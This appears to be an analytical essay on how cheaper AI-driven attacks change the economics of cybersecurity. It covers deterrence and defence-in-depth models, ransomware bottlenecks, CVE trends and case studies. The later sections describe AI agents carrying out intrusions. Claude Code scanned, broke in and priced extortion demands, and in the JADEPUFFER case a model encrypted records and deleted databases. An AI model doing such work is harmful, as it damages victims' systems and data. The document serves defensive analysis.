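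Other models lead to the same condition. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) considers how much an extra dollar of attack spending raises the chance of success. If AI increases that amount, attackers can take on systems that used to cost them too much. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026), attacks on a defended target become unprofitable once the defence blocks more than a share 1 − c / G of them. With the figures above, that share rises from 90% to 99.9%.

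A defender can also make a break-in less useful by ending it sooner. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race between one attacker and one organisation that runs an AI system. The organisation finds and fixes flaws at rate m. If the attacker finds one first, the organisation repairs the damage at rate μ. The attacker gives up when

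m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is what he gains for each unit of time that he can use the flaw, r is how quickly a unit of his effort finds flaws, and c is the cost of that effort. If c falls a hundredfold, the organisation can still deter him by becoming ten times faster at both finding and repairing. If it does nothing, the change is drastic. An organisation that had only just deterred the attacker would face a 90% chance that he wins the race for the next flaw.

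Deterrence also becomes harder to justify financially. With repair speed fixed, full deterrence is worth paying for only if adding a unit to the organisation's discovery rate costs less than L × c / (2 × v × r), where L is the organisation's own loss per unit of time. This limit falls in proportion to c. Unless AI cuts the cost of the organisation's own testing in the same proportion, an organisation for which full deterrence was worth the cost may do better to accept some break-ins.

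### Searching for good targets at a hundredth of the cost

Individuals were also protected because criminals could not tell which few of them were worth attacking. An attacker needed signs that were about T / d times as common among good targets as among other people, where T is the success rate he needs and d is the share of people who are good targets. If attempts become a hundred times cheaper, T also falls a hundredfold. The table recalculates Herley's figures, plus a case with more good targets, with T a hundred times lower.

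| Share of good targets (d) | Old success rate needed (T) | Old T / d | New T / d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 500 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the first row, the attacker makes money by attacking everyone, so he no longer needs signs to pick out good targets. In the second, he needs signs that are five times as common among good targets as among other people, which is easier than reading mammograms, where the ratio is 14.5. The city of a million people has 100 good targets. An attacker whose signs led him to 50 of them could once afford to attack 1,000 residents, and can now afford to attack 100,000.

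The last two rows are still difficult for the attacker. Someone with a weakness that only one person in 100,000 has, and that nobody can see from outside, would still be fairly well protected. Software also hardly changes Herley's example for the third row, reading a stranger's screen or keyboard from close by, because somebody has to be in the room.

The rerun may understate the danger because it holds d constant. A good target is someone who would yield more than the attempt costs, so cheaper attempts turn some poor targets into good ones.

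### Companies that relied on attackers not bothering

Murphy and Stone apply similar reasoning to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. They first claim that such organisations are common, citing a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

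They then infer that managers neglect security because they don't expect an attack, or don't expect one to do much harm. They support this by noting that companies tend to increase security spending dramatically after an attack. The inference is the weakest step, because the survey figures show which measures firms lack but not why. A firm with no training programme may be short of money or staff.

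Murphy and Stone think these managers were broadly right until recently, because skilled attackers were too few and too afraid of prison to reach most companies. After a quiet year, managers had no reason to ask for a bigger budget. If AI can do the attackers' work, coach beginners and hide who is responsible, attackers will reach firms they used to pass over.

Faster attacks make this worse for firms that install updates late. One researcher used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions of several serious flaws and the history of changes to the code to produce working attacks within hours. A firm that takes two weeks to install an update would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

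The main case study is the American credit agency Equifax. In March 2017 the maker of a widely used software component announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax's staff updated their systems within days but missed one old web application, because the company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Intruders got in through it in May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit had listed the weaknesses in this process years before. The case is good evidence that firms can know about a problem and fail to fix it, but poor evidence that obscurity used to protect them, since the intruders worked for the Chinese state and wanted the data Equifax held.

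Murphy and Stone accept that AI also helps defenders, but they expect trailing-edge organisations to benefit late. Software makers already fix flaws quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, says 96.9% of the flaws it reported were fixed before its deadline for publishing them. The delay comes from customers who don't install the fixes. An AI system that kept track of a company's machines might have found Equifax's forgotten application, but each company would have to fit such a system to its own network. A firm that waits for an attack before acting may also have to compete with many others for the same security staff.

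Another objection is that criminals attack few companies to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is hard to maintain as the number of attackers grows, and that even attackers who hold back misjudge the damage they do. The gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause shortages.

### Whether breaking in was ever the scarce step

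The strongest reply to Murphy and Stone agrees that vulnerable companies far outnumber attackers but draws the opposite conclusion. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in a RUSI commentary that access to victims has never limited the ransomware business, because so many companies are poorly defended. A tool that finds more ways in therefore gives criminals more of what they already have plenty of. Lyne and MacColl compare most gangs to badly run start-ups, which keep using whatever works and innovate only when their income falls.

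Lyne and MacColl say the bottleneck comes after the break-in, when a gang has to deal with its victims. Their example is Cl0p's MOVEit campaign. ITPro's *MOVEit cyber attack* reported that the gang, instead of contacting its victims, posted a notice giving them seven days to get in touch. Some security specialists suspected the gang had taken too much data to work out who owned it.

Others saw signs of overload too. In Computer Weekly's *One month after MOVEit*, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described Cl0p as a small team with more data and victims than even a big team could easily handle. In the same article, Christopher Budd of Sophos compared the gang to a helpdesk swamped during the holidays. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, told Cybersecurity Dive that Cl0p was probably naming victims in batches to avoid having more negotiations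 at once than it could manage.

These are outsiders' guesses, and the notice has another possible explanation. A victim who replies shows that it is worried, so the notice may have saved the gang the work of finding out who would pay. Herley thinks fraudsters mention Nigeria for a similar reason.

Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) estimated that Cl0p's campaign might still bring in $75 million to $100 million, nearly all from a small number of victims who paid far more than the average ransom. The gang had raised its demands sharply and focused its limited time on the victims who would pay most, as the model would predict.

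In the model, K is really the smaller of two capacities: how many firms the attacker can break into, and how many victims he can deal with afterwards. Suppose AI has removed the first limit, but he can still extort only ten of the 1,000 firms each year. He will want the ten with the highest profit per victim, which is

G − c / p

When an attempt cost $10,000, getting into the careful firm cost an attacker $150,000 more than getting into an ordinary one. At $100 an attempt, the difference is $1,500 ($2,000 for the careful firm and $500 for an ordinary one). If the attacker expects the careful firm to pay even 2% more than the others, he will choose it.

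So rank still matters when a gang can handle only a few victims, but it depends on how much a victim is likely to pay, and strong defences against entry hardly affect it. In Coveware's examples, a dental practice with no backups and all its files locked will probably pay, but not much. A large public company will probably refuse, but would pay a great deal if it gave in. Good backups would move either of them down the list. But the gang may not learn about the backups until it is inside, and a company that it then ignores has still had a break-in. By early July 2023 the MOVEit thefts had exposed the data of at least 17 million people, whether or not the gang negotiated over it.

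Criminals can also avoid negotiating. Coveware describes mass attacks on network storage devices in which criminals typically charge a low fixed price, because paying people to haggle would cost too much. At $500 per break-in, criminals who demanded a fixed $5,000 would break even if one victim in ten paid.

### Whether AI makes victims cheaper to handle

Lyne and MacColl expect this to be the first stage of ransomware that AI affects. The gang FulcrumSec used a language model to search stolen data for material to use in a negotiation. Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace that opened in March 2026, sells data from ransomware attacks, so thieves can earn something from victims they failed to extort.

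The gang TITAN claims to have gone further, with its own AI tool that ranks stolen documents by confidentiality, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the most the victim can certainly pay, according to *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The tool supposedly processes up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. The Russian security company Positive Technologies passed on the claim, but it comes from criminals who benefit if victims believe it. Leaked chats from another gang, The Gentlemen, show members discussing a similar tool, which suggests the idea, at least, is common.

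Lyne and MacColl found little evidence that gangs had adopted AI widely, and expected them to do so only if existing methods became much less profitable. Gangs earned about 39% less per claimed victim in 2025 than in 2024, so by this reasoning they have a motive to adopt it. Later reports show more use. In September, Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware & IA : l'union tant attendue est avérée*, reported that extortionists were using AI both to exploit stolen data and to run attacks. In November, Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA*, added Rhysida to a growing list of gangs whose affiliates attack with AI.

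People still take part in these attacks. The gang behind Aur0ra gave AI agents stolen passwords and let them work through victims' networks (Markovic, 2026, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*). In an attack on European schools that the security company Bitdefender investigated, a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*).

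Language models are good at sorting files and answering messages, so the second capacity limit will probably loosen some time after the first does. If it does, a gang will no longer have to choose its ten best victims, and a firm's protection will again depend on whether c / p exceeds G.

### What one firm's defence does to other firms

Attackers' capacity also determines whether a firm that protects itself harms its neighbours. In the earlier example of visible locks, a firm spends $5,000 a year to cut the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 15%, and a break-in costs the victim $1 million.

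| | Capacity 50, $10,000 per attempt | Capacity over 1,000, $100 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit to the first firm that improves | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Effect on the total number of break-ins | None | One fewer every 20 years |
| Yearly benefit to each firm if all 1,000 improve | $2,500 | $50,000 |

In the left-hand column, the first firm's gain is entirely its neighbours' loss, which is Shavell's diversion effect. In the right-hand column, the attacker was already trying every firm, so the break-ins that the first firm prevents aren't diverted to the others. The improvement is worth its price whatever the other firms do.

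Under the old conditions, the thousand firms could have ended the attacks altogether by getting p below 10% at every firm, but now they would have to get it below 0.1%.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, considers an attacker who has to choose among firms and picks the one with the highest expected value. Each firm's spending pushes him towards the others, so firms spend too much on private defence. They also spend too little on pooling what they detect. Pooled warnings can reveal a campaign that no single company could recognise, but each contributor gets only a share of the benefit. Bono argues for both claims but does not derive them from the formal model. The overspending would fade as the attacker's capacity grew, because he would have less need to choose, but the underspending on shared warnings would remain.

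Firms might then also spend too little on private defence. Murphy and Stone stress that much of the harm from a break-in falls on outsiders, such as customers whose stolen passwords also open their other accounts. When attackers had to choose among targets, firms at least spent more to divert them to others. Without that incentive, a firm considers only its own losses.

*Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?* (Li and Liao, 2025) simulates one ransomware attacker against nine targets over 100 rounds, with AI on both sides. The attacker ranks targets by expected profit, skips those that would lose it money and stops when its budget runs out. It starts with 500 units, and attacking all nine targets would cost 900, so at first it has to choose among them. But its winnings go back into the budget, which generally grew, so successful attacks can remove the limit on how many targets it can attack.

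In the run that Li and Liao present, the attacker's profits eventually declined at three of the nine targets, where the target's AI had overtaken the attacker's. Being ahead of the other targets was not enough, which is likely in this model because an attack's chance of success depends only on the attacker's AI level relative to the target's. The attacker also learns from all nine targets, while each target learns only from the attacks on itself. Li and Liao think this probably explains why the attacker usually came out ahead. Pooled warnings of the kind Bono favours would reduce that advantage.

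Bashir and colleagues simulated agents that can both attack and defend, and that copy whichever strategies earn more. When each agent met only its four nearest neighbours, defenders formed clusters in which attacks died out. When any agent could meet any other, attackers and defenders coexisted under a much wider range of conditions. Real companies don't attack one another and copy the winners, so the result is only suggestive. But an attacker who can easily reach everyone is closer to the second case, where a firm isn't protected by having careful neighbours.

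## How defences hold up against many attempts

The careful firm's 5% yearly risk assumes that the attacker tries once and gives up. But each further try is profitable too, so he has good reason to keep coming back until one works. If the attempts are independent, so that the failure of one says nothing about the next, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

where (1 − p)^m is the chance that all of them fail.

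| Independent attempts | Careful firm (p = 5%) | Ordinary firm (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |

After one attempt, the ordinary firm is four times as likely as the careful one to have suffered a break-in, but after 100 the two are almost equally likely to have suffered one. To keep its risk at 5% against 20 attempts, the careful firm would have to cut p to about 0.26%, or one success in 390 attempts.

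### When repeating an attack achieves nothing

Twenty attempts have this effect only if they differ. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that worms and botnets make many attempts, but against any one target these typically all succeed or all fail. A worm that relies on one flaw cannot get into a company that has fixed it, however often it tries. If the careful firm's 5% is the chance that it still has the flaw, its risk is 5% whether the worm tries once or a million times. An attacker who knows ten different methods and uses each twice has ten independent attempts, not 20, and a 40% chance of getting in.

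AI matters here because a model can vary its approach, as a human intruder does. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos Preview got through a network called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. At that rate, five independent runs would have a 99% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and more runs would not have helped if it lacked the skill. Copies of one model also share the same training, so their attempts probably overlap more than different people's would.

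### Several defences at once

Few companies rely on a single defence. Under defence in depth, an attacker has to get past several separate ones, such as a password, a firewall, antivirus software and limits on what each account may do. Let f be the chance that one defence fails against a given attempt, and n the number of defences. If they fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability p = f^n, and the chance of a break-in over m attempts is

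1 − (1 − f^n)^m

Lohn calls this a blockade. The table shows it for defences that each fail 20% of the time.

| Defences | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Break-in within 1,000 attempts | Break-in within 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 1 in 390,625 | 0.3% | 92% |
| 12 | 1 in 244 million | 0.0004% | 0.4% |

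Each extra defence makes an attempt five times less likely to succeed, so a little over four extra defences offset a thousandfold rise in attempts. Five would also be enough to make a break-in cost the attacker as much as one at the careful firm did before attempts became cheap, since that required p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to fall to 0.05%. This protection does not depend on how well other firms are defended.

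Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential increases in attacks, though the increase needed depends on the defences. In one of his examples, a firm has ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, so five attempts have a 0.1% chance of a break-in. To keep the risk at 0.1% against five million attempts, the firm would need about 27 defences. Those 17 extra defences are few compared with the millionfold increase in attempts, but they would still be a lot for the firm's staff to run.

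### Slowing intruders down

Defences can also help without stopping anyone, if they delay an intruder long enough for someone to notice him. Let τ be the time it takes to get past one defence and λ the rate at which defenders detect intruders. The chance of getting past all n defences unnoticed is

e^(−λτn)

When λτ = 1, an intruder gets past each defence unnoticed 37% of the time. With eight defences and 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 29%. That chance rises to almost 100% if only the attackers become twice as fast, and falls to about 1 in 9,000 if only the defenders do.

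If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same and each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker can make more attempts each year. Lohn thinks some parts of an attack will be hard to speed up. Software already does the scanning, phishing has to wait for a person to open the message, and network speed limits how fast files can be stolen. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or locking an account after several wrong passwords.

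Responding faster may also be the best use of money when attacks are cheap. Majumdar and Chavan modelled how an organisation should divide its spending between finding flaws and ending break-ins sooner, at different attacker costs. At the lowest attacker cost they tried, the organisation did best by putting all its extra spending into ending break-ins sooner. Compared with an organisation that could only spend more on finding flaws, it was compromised for 62% less time, and its total costs, including losses, were 38% lower.

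### Attackers who learn

So far, a failed attempt has taught the attacker nothing. Lohn also considers attackers who remember what they have learned. In the extreme case, each defence stops the first attempt and the attacker then knows how to beat it, so eight defences fall after 16 attempts. In a less extreme version, he keeps trying until he happens to beat a defence, which then stays broken for him. On average he will have failed

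n(1 − f) / f

times by the time he has beaten them all. For eight defences that each fail 20% of the time, this comes to 32 failures. An attacker who learned nothing would need about 390,000 attempts to get past all eight at once.

Extra defences therefore add much less protection against attackers who learn, and the firm depends on catching them. Lohn assumes that when defenders detect an attacker, they repair everything he has broken and he has to start again. If d is the chance that defenders notice each failed attempt, and A is the number of attackers, the chance that at least one gets through unnoticed is

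1 − [1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − f)/f)]^A

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break (f = 5%), and defenders notice 5% of attempts. An attacker will typically fail 285 times before getting through, and the chance that nobody notices any failure is about 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through undetected is just over 4%. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to slightly different firms.

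| Defences | Share of attempts noticed | Chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5% | 4% |
| 15 | 10% | About 1 in 100 million |
| 15 | 4% | 59% |
| 12 | 5% | 57% |
| 10 | 5% | Almost 100% |

Lohn stresses how much a defender gains from doubling the detection rate, the number of defences or the effort needed to break each one. But this sensitivity also makes small shortfalls dangerous. A firm would have trouble telling whether it detects 5% of attempts or 4%, yet detecting 4% instead of 5% raises its risk from 4% to 59%.

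Attacking on this scale would also be expensive. If defenders notice one attempt in 20, an attacker makes about 20 attempts before they remove him, which costs $2,000 at $100 per attempt. A hundred thousand such campaigns would cost about $200 million and give a 4% chance of getting into one company. No ransomware gang would pay that, but a government that badly wanted to get into that company might.

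The example also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because, Lohn argues, defenders might be listening and would fix whatever they heard about. This is plausible for rival criminals, but less so for thousands of AI agents run by one person, since they could share their findings privately.

### Defences that fail together

Lohn's formulas also assume that defences fail independently. Suppose one password system controls all eight of a firm's defences, and one attempt in 1,000 obtains an administrator's password. The chance of a break-in over 1,000 attempts then rises from 0.3% to about 63%, and a ninth defence behind the same password would hardly lower that chance.

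Shared software can have the same effect across many companies at once. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls working on the security team of an investment bank in January 2003, when a worm called SQL Slammer spread across the internet. In under ten minutes, it scanned more than 90% of the internet and infected nearly every vulnerable machine. On paper, the bank had a strong security team and a programme for fixing flaws, but neither helped much against Slammer and the other worms of the time, which exploited Microsoft's insecure software. The bank had to disconnect from the internet for a week.

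An attack through a supplier can also make a company's own defences irrelevant. Bono gives the example of intruders who used SolarWinds' network software to reach its customers. Once attackers control the supplier, the break-in spreads to its customers automatically. Bono notes that shared warnings can't prevent that, but they can help customers detect what the intruders do next.

Security products have flaws of their own. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that security tools were among the products attackers exploited soonest after a flaw became public. Attackers also kept finding flaws in firewalls and other equipment that connects a company to the internet. A firm that counts such a firewall as a defence may instead be giving attackers another way in.

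Fifteen separate defences may also be more than most firms have. Lohn lists six common ones: passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, restricted permissions and two kinds of monitoring. A public website may have only a filter for hostile traffic and a check on what visitors type. Each added defence costs money, slows work down or annoys staff. Some defences do nothing against a particular attack, and Lohn counts these as failures. For example, someone who logs in with a stolen password may never trigger the antivirus software.

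Some of Lohn's simplifications make defences look weaker than they are. He treats all defences as equally strong, which is the worst case for a given average. Two defences that fail 10% and 30% of the time together let through 3% of attempts, while two that each fail 20% of the time let through 4%. He also ignores that fixing a hole after catching one attacker may shut out others who had found it. He presents the models as a starting point for debate, not a final answer on whether AI favours attackers.

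### When both sides look harder for flaws

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models to search software for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into the search. In their model, a system has V flaws, the attacker finds a of them and the defenders find b, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, which on average number

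a × (1 − b / V)

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Found by both | Left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two people who each find a few of many flaws rarely find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, more searching helps the defenders, who have found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of armies holding a border. When there are few troops, the attacker can concentrate on a gap, but a large enough defending army can cover the whole border.

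They thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous. Better tools increase the effort on both sides, which helps attackers at first. But if everyone uses similar tools, both sides will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run they expected defenders to win if the tools could find most flaws in a system faster than programmers added new ones.

In the model, no new flaws are added, and a flaw is harmless once defenders find it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Defenders can therefore be well past the halfway point in finding flaws and still be falling behind.

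No single measure settles which side is ahead, either. In an earlier paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to how difficult attacks are, how much damage they do or how strong the incentive to attack is, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable.

### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

Software makers and researchers record flaws in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the forecasting team at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 entries for the year, 46% more than it had originally forecast. By 13 November, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had counted 100,222. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 48,150 for all of 2025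 and quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, who attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI.

The number of flaws that attackers use has not grown nearly as fast as the number published. Garrity, of VulnCheck, compared the number of flaws first known to have been used by attackers in each half-year with the number published in the same period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026. VulnCheck still put it at about 1.4% in November. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be used. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%.

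When the total number of flaws grows fast, the number exploited rises even if the share exploited stays steady. At a share of 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, up 10% on the previous six months. He warns that attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the share for 2026 may rise.

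Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Attackers seem to have already had more flaws than they could use, as Lyne and MacColl argue about ransomware gangs. If so, the extra flaws matter less than whether AI lets attackers use more of them. However, VulnCheck counts only detected and reported attacks, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

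Repairs to flaws found with AI have been slow. The organisations that received Anthropic's Mythos model in April use it to find flaws in important software through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed.

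On the same date, Anthropic (2026) said on its dashboard that it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had fixed 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to what each number counts. The 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 includes only findings that the ledger labels as fixed. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject.

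The dashboard suggests that repairs are speeding up, though from a low base. On 22 May it listed 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, according to a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. By November the share fixed had risen from 6% to 12%, while the number of reports had more than tripled. About 4,500 reported flaws still had no fix. These figures exclude software that Glasswing's partners repair in private.

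Checking takes people's time as well. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that it has confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings, only about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Maintainers can be harder to convince. VulnCheck reports that the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

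More than 1,600 of the ledger's findings are duplicates, many of them repeating Anthropic's own earlier findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Repeated searches with similar AI models evidently find some of the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's theoretical model, this overlap helps defenders, because an attacker with a similar AI model would often find flaws the defenders already knew about. But the attacker could still use any that nobody had fixed.

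Estimates of how long defenders have to install a fix vary widely, but they are falling. Garrity's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Healey says the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack has shrunk from 10 months to 3 hours in five years. The two figures can't be measures of the same thing. Garrity also found that 23% of the flaws attackers used were already in use on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. For those flaws, even an immediate update would have come too late.

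According to Healey, organisations take 243 days on average to fix a flaw, about three times Garrity's median. He expects AI to eventually expose most flaws in old software, making its replacements far safer. Until then, he thinks AI will mainly protect the best-funded security teams and the customers of large technology platforms.

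## Who was hit in recent attacks run with AI

If AI lets attackers try every firm, as in the thousand-firm example, well-defended firms should start to appear among the targets. Investigators have now described enough attacks run with AI to check whether this is happening, although they rarely know how many targets kept the attackers out.

### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the campaign in unusual detail because Amazon investigators found the attacker's plans, tools and victims' data unprotected on a server. The investigators think the attacker was one person or a small group, probably motivated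 by money.

The attacker's software scanned the internet for firewall login pages left open to everyone, then tried common passwords. It got in where the password was weak and the firewall required no second proof of identity, such as a one-time code. The attacker did not use any flaw in the firewalls. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*, the victims' only apparent common feature was a FortiGate that anyone could reach over the internet. This part of the campaign was a scalable attack in Herley's sense, so each owner's safety depended on their own password and settings.

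The firewalls' settings files then gave the attacker more passwords and a map of each internal network. The attacker used at least two commercial AI models. One wrote the tools and drew up attack plans with expected success rates and time estimates. The other helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. The attacker once gave it a map of a victim's whole internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. The attacker took complete password databases from several organisations and went after backup servers. AWS thinks this may have been preparation for ransomware.

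Better-defended networks mostly held out. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because services were patched, ports were closed or flaws did not affect the victim's software version. At one organisation the attacker had already broken into, the notes describe the main systems as "well-protected". In such cases the attacker moved on to easier targets.

AWS therefore found scale and displacement at different stages of the same campaign. The attacker did not have to choose which firewalls to scan, so a strong password on one did not send the attacker to another. Displacement came later, inside networks, where someone still had to direct the work. Hours that the attacker did not waste on a patched network probably went to other victims.

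The campaign is weaker evidence about how many organisations resisted. Some of the 600 firewalls belonged to the same organisation or to a company that managed networks for others, and AWS gives no count of attempts. The attacker also had limited skill and could not adapt when the AI's plan failed. Later models, which can get through the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, might have helped the attacker more.

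### One database and a group of schools

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), named after Sysdig's label for the attacker, describes two machines. One ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and had a known flaw. It was probably a decoy that researchers were watching, since the account mentions planted text and a "jail" on it. The real target was the other machine, a company's working database server.

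The model searched the Langflow machine for passwords and keys, then attacked the database server. When a login it had created there failed, it found and fixed the fault within 31 seconds. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and whole databases, and left a ransom note.

The attacker may have had no way to profit. The model never saved the decryption key, so paying would not have recovered the records. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation but also a live wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the model had copied it or the attacker owned it. Attacks like this would make victims less willing to trust other gangs' promises.

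Sysdig soon qualified its account. In an interview quoted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. Someone had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and supplied it. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks the lost key and the odd Bitcoin address suggest that the attacker was an amateur. Silicon Canals argues that if people still have to pick each victim and find the passwords, the bottleneck has moved instead of disappearing. Brandefense (2026) points out that the whole account rests on one company's research.

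These critics show that the model did not choose its victim, though not that a person did the technical work. Because the model did not choose, the case can't be used to judge whether AI agents skip hard targets. The database server was also an easy target, with an administrator account open to the internet, a flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020.

The attacker returned to the same Langflow machine in July with a program that targets about 180 file types, including those that store AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. If the machine was a decoy, no real owner had failed to repair it, but the return still supports assuming that attackers may try the same target more than once.

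In the attack on UK schools by an affiliate of the ransomware gang 3AM, Baciu inferred from the timing of commands how a person and an AI agent had divided the work. On nine occasions when a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten all of it. Moving to a new task took minutes. This pattern would fit a person choosing each step and a language model handling the retries.

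The attacker broke into one school and then reached others in the same group by setting up links that let accounts from one school's network log in to another's. The other schools were probably attacked because of their connection to the first, so being safer than schools elsewhere would have done little to protect them. Their own defences could still have helped. Baciu notes that such links are rarely created, so an alarm for new ones would take little effort to run.

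### Campaigns that Anthropic detected

Anthropic can see some attacks from the attacker's side because the attackers use its Claude models. Three of its reports describe campaigns against many organisations: *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). For four of these campaigns, the reports give some count of both targets and victims.

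| Campaign | Targets | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion by one criminal, mid-2025 | Thousands of remote-access systems scanned | Potentially 17 or more organisations in a month |
| Espionage by a Chinese state group, September 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Espionage by Chinese speakers, at least two of them students | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Political hacking by one French speaker, spring 2026 | 42 | At least 14 |

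The extortionist gave written instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which scanned for weak systems, helped break in and sorted the stolen data. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic. To illustrate the method, Anthropic simulated a session summary, which lists several companies as "abandoned targets" while the work concentrated on a government financial institution. It doesn't include a reason, so those companies may have had better defences or been worth less to the attacker.

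One person handled both the break-ins and the extortion for seventeen victims in a month, a rate of about 200 a year. Lyne and MacColl of RUSI think the work of dealing with victims limits ransomware gangs, and this case suggests that AI can loosen that limit. However, Anthropic reports only what the criminal demanded, not what anyone paid.

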